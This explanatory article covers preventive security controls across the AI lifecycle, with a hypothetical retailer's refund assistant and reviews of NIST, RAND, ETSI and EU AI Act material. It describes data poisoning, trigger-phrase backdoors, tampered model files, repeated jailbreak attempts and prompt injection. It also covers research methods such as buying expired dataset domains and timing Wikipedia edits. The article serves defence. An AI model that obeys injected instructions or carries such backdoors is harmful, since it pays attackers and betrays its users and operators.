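# Preventive security controls across the AI system lifecycle

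## What preventive controls are and what they change

A preventive security control is a measure that stops an attack from succeeding even if nobody notices or responds to it. Locked doors and passwords are examples. Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use these too, but they also need controls that are rarely needed for ordinary software, such as checks on the text a model learns from, filters on what people may ask it, and limits on what it may do after reading a stranger's email.

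*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27002, 2022), the international catalogue of security controls, defines a control broadly, as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that a control may not always have its intended effect. Its definition of an attack includes failed attempts, so attacks and losses are counted separately. A preventive control can reduce either the number of attacks or the share of them that end in a loss.

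### Function decides the class

Two other classes of control apply once an attack has begun. A detective control reveals an attack that is under way or completed, so that someone can respond. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage afterwards. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a detective control that alerts an operator when a network user has just downloaded unapproved software. This control is an intrusion detection system, and the software is already on the machine when it sends the alert.

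A control's class depends on what it does where it is deployed, so one product can belong to several classes. One example is a classifier, a small model that scores each incoming request for signs of harmful intent. If the operator sets it to block high-scoring requests before they reach the main model, it is a preventive control, because the attacker gets no answer. If the operator sets it, with the same threshold, to alert the security team while the main model answers as usual, it is a detective control, because it recognises the attack but the attacker gets the answer before anyone reads the alert.

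Sources classify antivirus software differently. Course material from FedVTE, a US government training programme, lists it as preventive, while NIST's example of a corrective control is an antivirus program that quarantines a suspicious file. Each label is right for a different stage in handling the file. According to ISO27001security, a website about the ISO/IEC standards, each of the 93 controls in the current catalogue is tagged as preventive, detective, corrective or a combination of these, depending on when it acts in an incident. A buyer can settle most cases by asking what would happen to an attack if nobody was reading the alerts.

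Detective controls also depend on more things going right. The FAIR Institute's standard, *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM™)* (2025), says detection requires evidence of the activity, a person or system to review it, and recognition that the activity is abnormal. A response must then follow. If any of these four steps fails, the loss continues. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time.

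### The lifecycle and the attacks on it

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on generative models mainly by whether they target training or the finished model in use. Deciding where to place controls requires more stages, partly because different organisations often do different parts of the work. Five are enough: data collection, training, release, deployment and operation.

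During **data collection**, a developer gathers the text, images or other material the model will learn from, much of it from the public web. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to this collection to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a single phrase can make the model comply with every request it would otherwise refuse.

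**Training** turns the data into a model, usually in a long first phase on a very large dataset (pre-training) and then in shorter phases on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets (fine-tuning). Poisoned data affects the model at this stage, and an attacker who can reach the training process can also plant a backdoor directly.

Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. At **release**, the developer transfers that file to its own servers or to the public. A tampered model file is one that somebody has altered, or built from the start, to carry a backdoor or other malicious content, and that a user then loads without knowing this. Vassilev and colleagues discuss maliciously built models as model poisoning. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further to remove its refusals.

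**Deployment** connects the model to the people and programs that will query it. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters through such queries, without access to the model file. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer or operator set it to refuse.

In **operation**, the model is in daily use, and it increasingly reads documents and web pages and uses tools such as email or a payment service. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, so that it follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. They call this form "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for text that the user types in. The attacker is a third party and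 the user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user.

An attacker can act at one stage of the lifecycle and cause harm at a much later one. For example, an attacker may plant a trigger phrase on a web page during data collection and use it a year later, when a company that had no part in the training is running the model.

### Avoidance, deterrence and resistance

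The FAIR Institute divides prevention into three functions and gives each a unit of measurement. Its model is general, but the attacks above fit into it. The institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists prompt injection and training data poisoning as threat methods alongside phishing and malware.

Avoidance reduces how often attackers come into contact with the thing they could harm, and its unit is the percentage reduction in contact. A firewall does this for a network. For an AI developer, keeping the weights on machines with no route to the internet does it, as does opening a model only to customers whose identity the company has checked. Avoidance is not always available. A retail website has to be reachable by strangers to be worth anything, and so does a public chatbot. An outer layer of defence can also count as avoidance for what lies behind it: a mail filter that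 deletes a malicious message keeps it away from the assistant that would have read it. (In NIST's vocabulary, to "avoid" a risk means something more drastic, namely to give up the activity that creates it.)

Deterrence acts after an attacker has come into contact with the asset. It lowers the probability that the attacker will act, by making the reward look smaller, the work harder or the personal risk greater, and is measured as the percentage reduction in that probability. NIST lists deterrent controls separately from preventative ones. The FAIR Institute's grouping, which treats deterrence as a form of prevention, is more useful for estimating losses, since an attack that nobody launches and an attack that fails both leave the asset unharmed. According to the standard, deterrence seldom works on everyone. It is probably weakest where attempts are anonymous and nearly free, as in much jailbreaking.

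Resistance controls make an attempted harmful action fail, and they are measured by the probability that they withstand it. Examples include passwords, restricted privileges and encryption. AI-specific examples include refusal training, blocking classifiers and a rule that lets an assistant read a calendar but not change it.

Why is one of the three enough? A loss by a given route needs all of the following: the attacker reaches the asset, then chooses to act, then succeeds. Its probability is a product,

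P(loss) = P(contact) × P(action, given contact) × P(success, given action),

and if any factor is zero, so is the result. The FAIR Institute describes this as an OR relationship between the functions, in contrast to the AND relationship between detection and response. In practice few controls bring a factor to zero. They make it smaller, and the product shrinks in proportion. The rule also applies route by route: a perfect limit on queries would stop model extraction and do nothing about an employee who walks out with the weights on a drive.

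### One attempt and a whole campaign

The value of a good but imperfect control depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Success per attempt is the chance that a single attempt works. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes towards one goal, and success per campaign is the chance that at least one of them works.

The link between the two takes three lines. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attacker make k attempts that do not affect one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the campaign succeeds with probability

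1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

When the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is small, it is close to p times k, so a tenfold cut in either gives about the same protection. A control that lowers p from 10% to 1% stops nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, but an attacker with a thousand tries is still almost certain to succeed at least once. The formula is a simplification, because real attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others.

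Language models are unusually vulnerable to repeated attempts because operators commonly let them choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request now and answer it later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, older open model, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and no change in wording. In their main benchmark, none of the same 50 plain requests had succeeded against Llama 2. After 100 tries each, half had produced at least one response that the stricter of two evaluators judged a success. That evaluator was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The looser one only checked for stock refusal phrases, and by its measure every request succeeded at least once. Even the 50% may be too high, since some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and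 picking among many responses magnifies an evaluator's mistakes. Still, the gap between none and half is about what the formula predicts. If every request had the same chance p of success on each try, a result of 50% after 100 tries would put p at about 0.7%, and a single round of 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports how many submissions teams in a prompt injection contest made before their first success against three defences. The average was 89 for a text classifier, 159 for a tool called TaskTracker and 506 for a language model acting as judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the spread around each was larger than the average. The judge took nearly six times as many submissions to beat as the classifier. That may be enough to stop an attacker typing by hand, but one with a script might make that many attempts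 in an afternoon.

The usual test result, the attack success rate, leaves out much of this because it gives only the share of attempts that succeeded in a test. The common version that Nguyen and colleagues describe counts a request as broken if any of several responses passes, so it measures a short series of attempts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes how the standard calculation counts a success the same whether it took one query or the entire budget. The paper's alternative score gives a success less weight the more extra queries it needed. A success rate is hard to use for choosing a control unless the number of tries allowed is also reported.

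A defender can lower the campaign figure in three ways. The first is to lower p, as refusal training and blocking classifiers do, but p has to be low across everything the attacker can reach. The FAIR Institute separates a control's capability (how well it works by design) from its coverage and its reliability. A classifier that stops 99% of attacks on a company's chat page has poor coverage if the company's programming interface runs without it, because attackers will use that interface instead.

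Lowering k, the number of attempts, reduces an attacker's chance of success even if the model remains as easy to fool. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 1%), limiting an attacker to five attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 5%. But most limits apply per account, so an attacker with twenty accounts can still make 100 attempts under a five-attempt limit.

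The third way is to remove a step that the attacker needs. An attack path is the sequence of steps that leads to a stated goal. To steal a file by prompt injection, an attacker might need a message to arrive and the assistant to read it, obey it, open the file, and send the contents to an outside address. If the assistant has no means of sending anything outside, p for that path is zero however large k becomes. However, the assistant then cannot write to outsiders for its rightful user either, and the attacker may look for a different path.

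### Where prevention has to carry the weight

Detection and response can still prevent much of the harm when it builds up slowly. The FAIR Institute calls the time between the start of a loss event and its peak "velocity". Someone who checks every hour has time to step in if a loss takes days to peak, but not if it takes hours and the checks are days apart. Several of the worst losses in an AI system leave almost no time to step in or cannot be undone.

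Stolen model weights are the clearest case of a loss that cannot be undone. Once the weights are copied, the owner can fix the vulnerability and perhaps identify the thief, but cannot take back the copy, and the filters and query limits on the owner's servers do not apply to it. Payments carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. An assistant with access to an account can act on an injected instruction in seconds, and whether the money can be recovered depends on the bank and the recipient.

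Problems introduced during training are hard to fix once the run has finished. According to Vassilev and colleagues, removing specific records exactly requires retraining the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version; approximate methods take less computation but offer weaker guarantees. Developers also can't count on later training to remove a backdoor, since Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. A check that rejects a bad document before the run takes very little work by comparison.

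Model extraction, which copies a model through its answers, can take a great many queries, so an operator who watches the traffic may be able to close the account while the copy is still poor. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

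## Deciding where each control belongs

To decide where to put its controls, an organisation can start by listing what it has to protect and what an attacker might want from it. It then draws an attack path for each of the attacker's goals and marks every step it can influence. Finally, it picks the marked step where a control would cover the most paths, be hardest to bypass and be easiest to reverse if the choice turns out to be wrong.

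A hypothetical retailer wants an assistant to answer its support email. It downloads an open model from a public repository, a website where anyone can upload models, and fine-tunes it on several years of customers' emails and staff replies. The assistant reads each email, writes an answer and can issue refunds through the retailer's payment service. Smaller shops also pay to use the assistant through an API (application programming interface, the channel that other programs use to query it). For these shops, the assistant drafts replies but cannot make payments.

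### From assets to attack paths

A list of assets can start from *Baseline Security Controls*, by the US research organisation RAND. *Baseline Security Controls* sorts what an AI system depends on into algorithms, computing power, data and people with privileged access. For the retailer, these include the model file, the servers, the old emails and the engineers who can start a training run. But RAND's groups describe the AI system itself, and most attackers here would want the money that the refund function pays out, so the list also has to include everything the assistant can access.

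The goals need to be specific enough that the retailer could tell whether an attacker had reached one. "Get a refund that the retailer does not owe" is specific enough, but "compromise the assistant" is too vague to draw an attack path to. A taxonomy of attacks can help the retailer find goals it has missed. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy with the same title as the 2025 one by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft, by Maia Hamin of NIST, arranges attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or paying refunds, so it fits the retailer's case better than a taxonomy of attacks on chatbots would.

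Four paths are enough to show how the method works.

| Path | What has to happen, in order |
|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A customer sends many genuine complaints containing an odd phrase, and staff grant the refunds. The retailer copies these exchanges into its training set. Fine-tuning links the phrase to a refund. Testers never try the phrase. The customer sends it to the assistant with a false claim. The payment service pays. |
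| Tampered model file | An attacker uploads an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. An engineer downloads it. The retailer loads and fine-tunes it, and the backdoor survives. The attacker emails the trigger. The payment service pays. |
| Extraction through the API | A competitor opens accounts, sends a large number of queries, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. |
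| Injected refund instruction | An attacker hides an instruction in an email. The assistant reads it, follows it and requests a refund. The payment service pays. |

The retailer can act on only some of these steps. It cannot control who uploads a model to a public repository, what a stranger writes in an email or what a competitor does on its own machines. It can decide where its engineers download models from and what they must check before loading one. It can also choose which old emails go into training, who gets an API account, how many queries each account may send and when the payment service pays.

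The retailer has more control over some of these steps than others. Training can make the assistant's model less likely to obey an instruction hidden in an email, but can't rule it out. Ordinary code determines whether the payment service pays, and it applies the same rule to every request, however persuasive the email was.

### Choosing the point

Three of the four paths end at the payment service, so one rule there would cover the poisoned data, the tampered file and the injected instruction. The service could issue a refund only for a recorded order that hasn't been refunded, only up to the price paid, and only to the card the customer used.

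Such a rule is also hard to bypass, because every refund goes through the payment service. A filter on incoming email may miss an instruction in another language or in an attachment, and it doesn't check chat messages if the retailer also connects the assistant to a chat window. However, the rule has to be in the payment service itself. If the retailer only writes it into the assistant's instructions, a hidden instruction may override it. And if the assistant also has a login to the tool that staff use for exceptional refunds, an attacker can get the money through that tool.

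Any control will sometimes block something legitimate, and where the control sits affects how quickly that can be fixed. If the refund rule rejects customers who paid partly with a gift card, the retailer can change the code the same day and let staff handle complaints in the meantime. If the retailer had instead trained the assistant to refuse suspicious refund requests, and it refused too many legitimate ones, fixing that would take another training run and another round of tests.

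These criteria leave out how much a control reduces the system's usefulness. Taking away the assistant's power to issue refunds would cover the same three paths, be even harder to go around and be just as easy to reverse, but the retailer would lose much of what it wanted the assistant for. A compromise is to let the assistant pay small refunds and send larger ones to staff for approval, which takes staff time and leaves the small refunds exposed.

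Even with the refund rule, the retailer needs earlier controls on the data and the model file, because a backdoored assistant could also send customers a link to a fake payment page, and that attack never reaches the payment service. The retailer also needs a separate control for extraction, which doesn't involve a refund.

| Path | Control | Stage | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
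| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Cap the number of training examples from any one customer | Data collection | An attacker with many customer accounts |
| Tampered model file | Before loading, compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published | Release | A model whose own developer built in the backdoor |
| Extraction through the API | Check who is behind each account and limit its queries | Deployment | Several approved customers pooling their answers |
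| Injected refund instruction | Pay only against a matching order | Operation | An undeserved refund on a genuine order |

The fingerprint check belongs to release because that is when a model file passes from one party to another. For the retailer, this happens before its own data collection affects the model. The order of the stages therefore depends partly on the party, because a firm that builds on somebody else's model starts with the result of a full lifecycle it did not control.

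### How far "as early as possible" holds

Security engineers often advise putting controls as early in the lifecycle as possible. This advice is sound for data poisoning, because rejecting a bad example before a training run is much cheaper than retraining afterward. The savings depend on who has to retrain. The retailer can repeat the fine-tuning from the downloaded model, but the developer of the original model might have to repeat pre-training, which is far more expensive. If the assistant was already answering customers when someone found the problem, staff also have to work out which of its past decisions to correct.

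A data check can be strict because wrongly rejecting a good email loses one example out of thousands, while accepting a poisoned one can mean another training run. Strictness is harder to justify when examples are scarce, or when it removes all the emails from one kind of customer, such as those who write in a less common language.

Placing a control early means placing it early on the attack path, which may be late in the system's life. The control may also have to run more than once. In an annotated outline for planned security guidance, NIST (2026) describes a company that uses AI to scan candidates' CVs and predict who will succeed. The company updates the model after interviews and hires, so material that strangers submitted during operation becomes training data. A check that ran only on the original dataset would miss it. The outline accordingly treats model maintenance as a separate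 stage, alongside training and deployment. If the retailer retrains its assistant every month on the latest emails, its cap on examples per customer has to apply both within each month and across months. Otherwise, a patient attacker could stay under the cap each month and still add many examples over time.

The advice fails for prompt injection. The hostile email does not yet exist when the retailer collects its data, trains the model or connects it to the payment service, so the retailer cannot screen it out at those stages. Training the assistant to ignore instructions in emails may help, but the attacker writes the email afterwards and can keep changing the wording until something works. The retailer should write the refund rule before launch, but it can only stop a payment once the assistant is in operation and a request for money arrives.

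Even within the operation stage, the earliest step is a poor place for the main control. A filter on incoming email has to detect hidden instructions, which people can phrase in endless ways, and real customers also write things like "please refund me immediately". At the payment step, the system can check a database for a matching order. The later step is better because legitimate and fraudulent requests are easier to tell apart there. An email filter may still be worth having as an inexpensive extra layer.

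The other two paths fall somewhere in between. The retailer cannot check a model file until somebody offers it for download, but it should check the file before loading it, since everything built on the file inherits its faults. Nobody can extract the assistant before it answers queries. The only measure against extraction that works before then is not offering an API, which means the retailer would lose the income from it.

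### Ranking controls by the threats they address

Drawing paths takes time, and many organisations start from a published list of controls instead. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, one of the more systematic lists, uses four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. It puts data under design and protection of the model weights under deploy.

One of RAND's tables lists 15 families of controls that recur across stages, and 11 of them, including access control, supply chain security and input validation, appear in all four. RAND says the repetition is intentional because each stage needs its own version of a safeguard. Access control, for instance, can mean deciding who may start a training run and later deciding who may query the model. The table is a useful reminder to carry a control forward, but because most families appear in every stage, it doesn't help the retailer decide which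 stage to spend its money on.

For priorities, RAND ranks the controls within each stage. It matches them to threats from two sources: OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, and BIML, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. It then calculates a weighted sum. In its simplest form, such a sum is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where aᵢ is 1 if the control addresses threat i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight, or importance, of that threat. RAND lists the controls in order of how much risk they could potentially reduce, and calls the order a "starting point for consideration" because each organisation's threats and existing controls differ.

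In a sum of this kind, a control scores the same for addressing a threat whether it stops nearly every attack or hardly any. Suppose each threat has a weight of 1 and, without any control, would cause one unit of loss through the same number of equally harmful attacks. A general input filter stops 10% of the attacks from each of four threats, and a refund rule stops 90% of the attacks from one threat. The filter scores 4 and the rule scores 1, but the filter prevents 0.4 units of loss and the rule prevents 0.9.

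Overlapping threat lists can also distort the score. In its table for models built into customer-facing products, RAND lists a control that requires staff to document and review changes to training data, code and configurations. Beside it are the threats "Training Data Poisoning", "Data Poisoning Attack" and "Data Manipulation", which come from different lists but describe much the same attack. Unless the weights correct for this, a control gains points when several lists include the threat it addresses.

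The printed order is also hard to reconstruct from the threats listed beside each control. In the table for models that a company uses internally, regular monitoring of the model's interface comes first with three threats, and input validation comes second with the same three and one more. If every threat has a positive weight, adding up the weights cannot put monitoring ahead. Encryption of data in transit has five threats but comes fourth. The order must reflect something besides the printed lists, perhaps a separate judgement for each pairing of control and threat. In the table for customer-facing products, monitoring and input validation have identical threats, but input validation comes before monitoring.

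Monitoring is usually a detective control, so its place at the top of a table is little evidence of what would stop an attack that nobody is watching for. Such scores also don't show whether two controls stop the same attempts, or whether an attacker can avoid them. Neither of the two short tables for the operating stage includes a limit on what an assistant may do with its tools, which is the most valuable control for the retailer. RAND has a longer list in an appendix, but the retailer would do better to draw its paths first and then check a list like RAND's for controls it has missed.

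### What official texts ask for

NIST is adapting two of its general security publications to AI, and neither adaptation is finished. The adaptations' names have changed since the drafts came out because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The broader of the two, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It follows the framework's six functions, Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Preventive controls mostly fall under Protect. In that function's item on identities and credentials, NIST advises giving each AI system its own traceable identity. For the retailer, this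 would mean that the assistant uses its own account at the payment service, with permission only to request refunds, and never a staff member's login.

The draft gives each item a priority from 1 to 3, and reviewers asked how NIST had arrived at them. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from an April meeting, set out four options: refine the three levels, add a fourth for what to do first, drop priorities, or replace them with a label for how far AI changes the usual security practice. In the sample tables, the item on credentials has priority 1 for securing AI systems under the existing scheme, but is labelled "Minimal" under the replacement. The label would mean only that AI changes little about managing credentials, but a hurried reader could conclude that credentials hardly matter.

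In mid-November 2026, the preliminary draft of December 2025 was still the only version of the Profile, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". A full public draft comes next, then a final version. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants wanted consistent terms for AI attacks and more worked use cases.

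The second project is closer to a method for placing controls. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. In its January 2026 outline, NIST proposes to label every selected control with the lifecycle stages where it applies and the attack in NIST's 2025 taxonomy that it addresses. An organisation could then start from an attack path and look up the controls for it. Several candidate controls in the outline match the retailer's attack paths: provenance for the training data, component authenticity for the model file, access enforcement for the API and least privilege for the assistant's refund account. NIST marks least privilege as "continuous" because it applies at every stage.

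The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when a machine will fail. The retailer would need the planned volumes on generative AI and on agents. It would also need a fair amount of ordinary security already in place, because NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. NIST meant to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). But the January outline is still the latest document on the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Use is optional, and NIST invites organisations to adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

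ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It groups 13 principles under five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The principles include identifying assets and evaluating threats, which are also the first steps in drawing attack paths.

The EU AI Act is binding law, though the relevant part does not apply yet. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. In activeMind.legal's reproduction of the text, technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The retailer's poisoned emails and tampered file fit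 this list directly. Extraction is arguably a confidentiality attack, and an injected instruction is arguably an input designed to make the model err. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions only prevention, but the article also covers detection and response. The article sets no required success rate and lets the provider choose the stage at which to apply controls, as long as the measures are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

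Article 15 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An assistant that answers a retailer's support emails and issues refunds probably falls outside it. If the retailer later let the same assistant decide which customers may buy on credit, Article 15 might well apply.

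## Data collection: controlling what enters the training set

To poison a model through its training data, an attacker has to place material somewhere the developer collects from, and the developer has to copy it. Enough of that material then has to stay in the dataset, pass the developer's cleaning and reach the model to affect what it learns. The developer can interfere with these steps before training starts by choosing sources, recording provenance, checking cryptographic hashes, restricting write access, removing duplicates and filtering. These controls apply only to training data, not to documents that an assistant looks up while running.

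### Choosing sources and recording provenance

Choosing sources blocks the attacker's first step, which is placing the material. If a company fine-tunes a model only on answers its own staff wrote, an outsider can't insert a poisoned example without breaking in or bribing somebody. This is realistic for a few thousand examples, but pre-training needs far more text than any company's staff could write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pre-training dataset, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Excluding the open web would leave very little to train on, so pre-training developers mostly choose which pages to take and in what form.

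A source's reputation is a poor guide to who can add content to it. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a respected newspaper may let anyone comment under its articles.

Provenance is a verifiable record of each item's history: the address it came from, the time of collection, a fingerprint of the file and any later processing. It becomes a preventive control only when a rule depends on it, for example that the pipeline rejects any file without a record or limits how much it accepts from any one contributor. Such a rule blocks the step where the developer copies the material. The retailer's cap on training examples per customer is one such rule, and staff can't apply it when they assemble the training set if an export has stripped the customers' account numbers from the old emails.

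A page's address alone can mislead, because a comment an attacker leaves on a newspaper's page has the newspaper's address. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts without a login. Doing so requires recording how text got onto the page as well as which page it was on.

### Files that change after review

Many large image datasets are lists of links with captions, because copyright, privacy or storage costs keep their maintainers from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. Some of the domains expire before then, and an attacker who buys one can replace the images at its links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different files at the same link.

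"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that, for about $60 in yearly domain fees, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the 400 million images it links to. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought expired domains from ten of them, returned only "not found" errors and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

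The researchers also tested on their own machines whether poisoning such a small share of a dataset could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, left the captions unchanged and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted image the wrong label chosen by the attacker. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

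A hash check blocks the substitution. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. When the maintainer reviews an image x, they compute its fingerprint h = H(x) and publish it with the link. A user who later downloads a file x′ keeps it only if H(x′) = h. If the list of hashes is genuine, the check works whether the attacker bought the domain or broke into the website. It does not detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer reviewed it.

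A strict hash check also discards harmless images that websites have changed, for example by resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million images in a 2018 copy of one dataset with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

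Users also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. After the team contacted maintainers, those of six datasets added image hashes, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to verify them. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes when the team revised the paper in 2024.

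Projects apply controls on what enters the training set unevenly. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that used Incidents1M, an image dataset whose publishers distribute it only as a list of links. The project's downloader checked that each file had arrived complete and continued until it had 100,000 intact images. This check rejects broken downloads, but it would accept a complete image that a linked domain's new owner had put there. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, says that securing web-scale datasets "will need to become a priority".

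### Timed edits

Hashes don't help if the official copy already contains the poison. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which dataset builders download. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot software processed articles in order of ID at a steady pace, so they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article.

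They estimate that an attacker who timed edits this way could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if no other defence had stopped the edits. They expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English.

The remedy is delay, which gives editors more time to undo a bad edit before anyone copies it for training. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, editors would undo 90% of bad edits within a one-day review window, compared with 50% within five minutes. A developer could get some of the same benefit alone by comparing a snapshot with a later one and leaving out text that editors soon removed. Delay works less well for articles and languages with few active editors, and it fails if the bad edit looks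 correct to a human reader.

### Restricting write access

After collection, a dataset may sit for months in the developer's storage, where many people and programs can reach it. Restricting write access prevents them from altering it. The collecting program can add files but not overwrite them, and any correction creates a new version that a second person approves.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard procedures do not cover insiders, or outsiders who use a trusted developer's credentials to modify an existing dataset. If most accounts have read-only access, an attacker who steals one of them cannot use it to change the data. Keeping the list of hashes under a separate account helps protect against theft of an account with write access, since the attacker would have to change both the data and the list. The main drawback is that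 these controls slow down work, including legitimate deletions.

Access rules and hash checks also have to remain in force until the data reaches the training machines. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, compared the SHA-256 hashes of all 64 data files with those recorded when the files were written. The researchers also checked the hashes of the configuration and of four model files saved from the first stage of training before each of the five times the training run started or resumed. Checks at each restart are useful because an attacker could swap in the wrong file, or someone could load it by mistake.

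### How many poisoned documents are enough

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a huge dataset dilutes any poisoned documents that get into it. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

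The attack tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

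A percentage limit on bad data therefore gives a false sense of security. Suppose a developer considers a dataset safe if at most 0.001% of its tokens are poisoned. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, this limit allows about 70 documents of the average length in the experiment, which is fewer than the number that failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 260 billion tokens, it allows about 1,550, or six times the 250 that worked. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

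Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish is only a nuisance, but they saw the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples with two other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and they used fine-tuning to teach models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

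The study did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour in a raw model, and a more complex behaviour might take more. It still suggests that developers should plan for attacks that use hundreds of documents, whatever the size of the dataset.

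### Duplicates and ordinary cleaning

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from repeating one poisoned document, which is the easiest way to get a few hundred into the training set. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, and comparing overlapping phrases finds near copies. But an attacker can easily vary each document. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents had different openings and gibberish, so a search for exact copies would have missed them.

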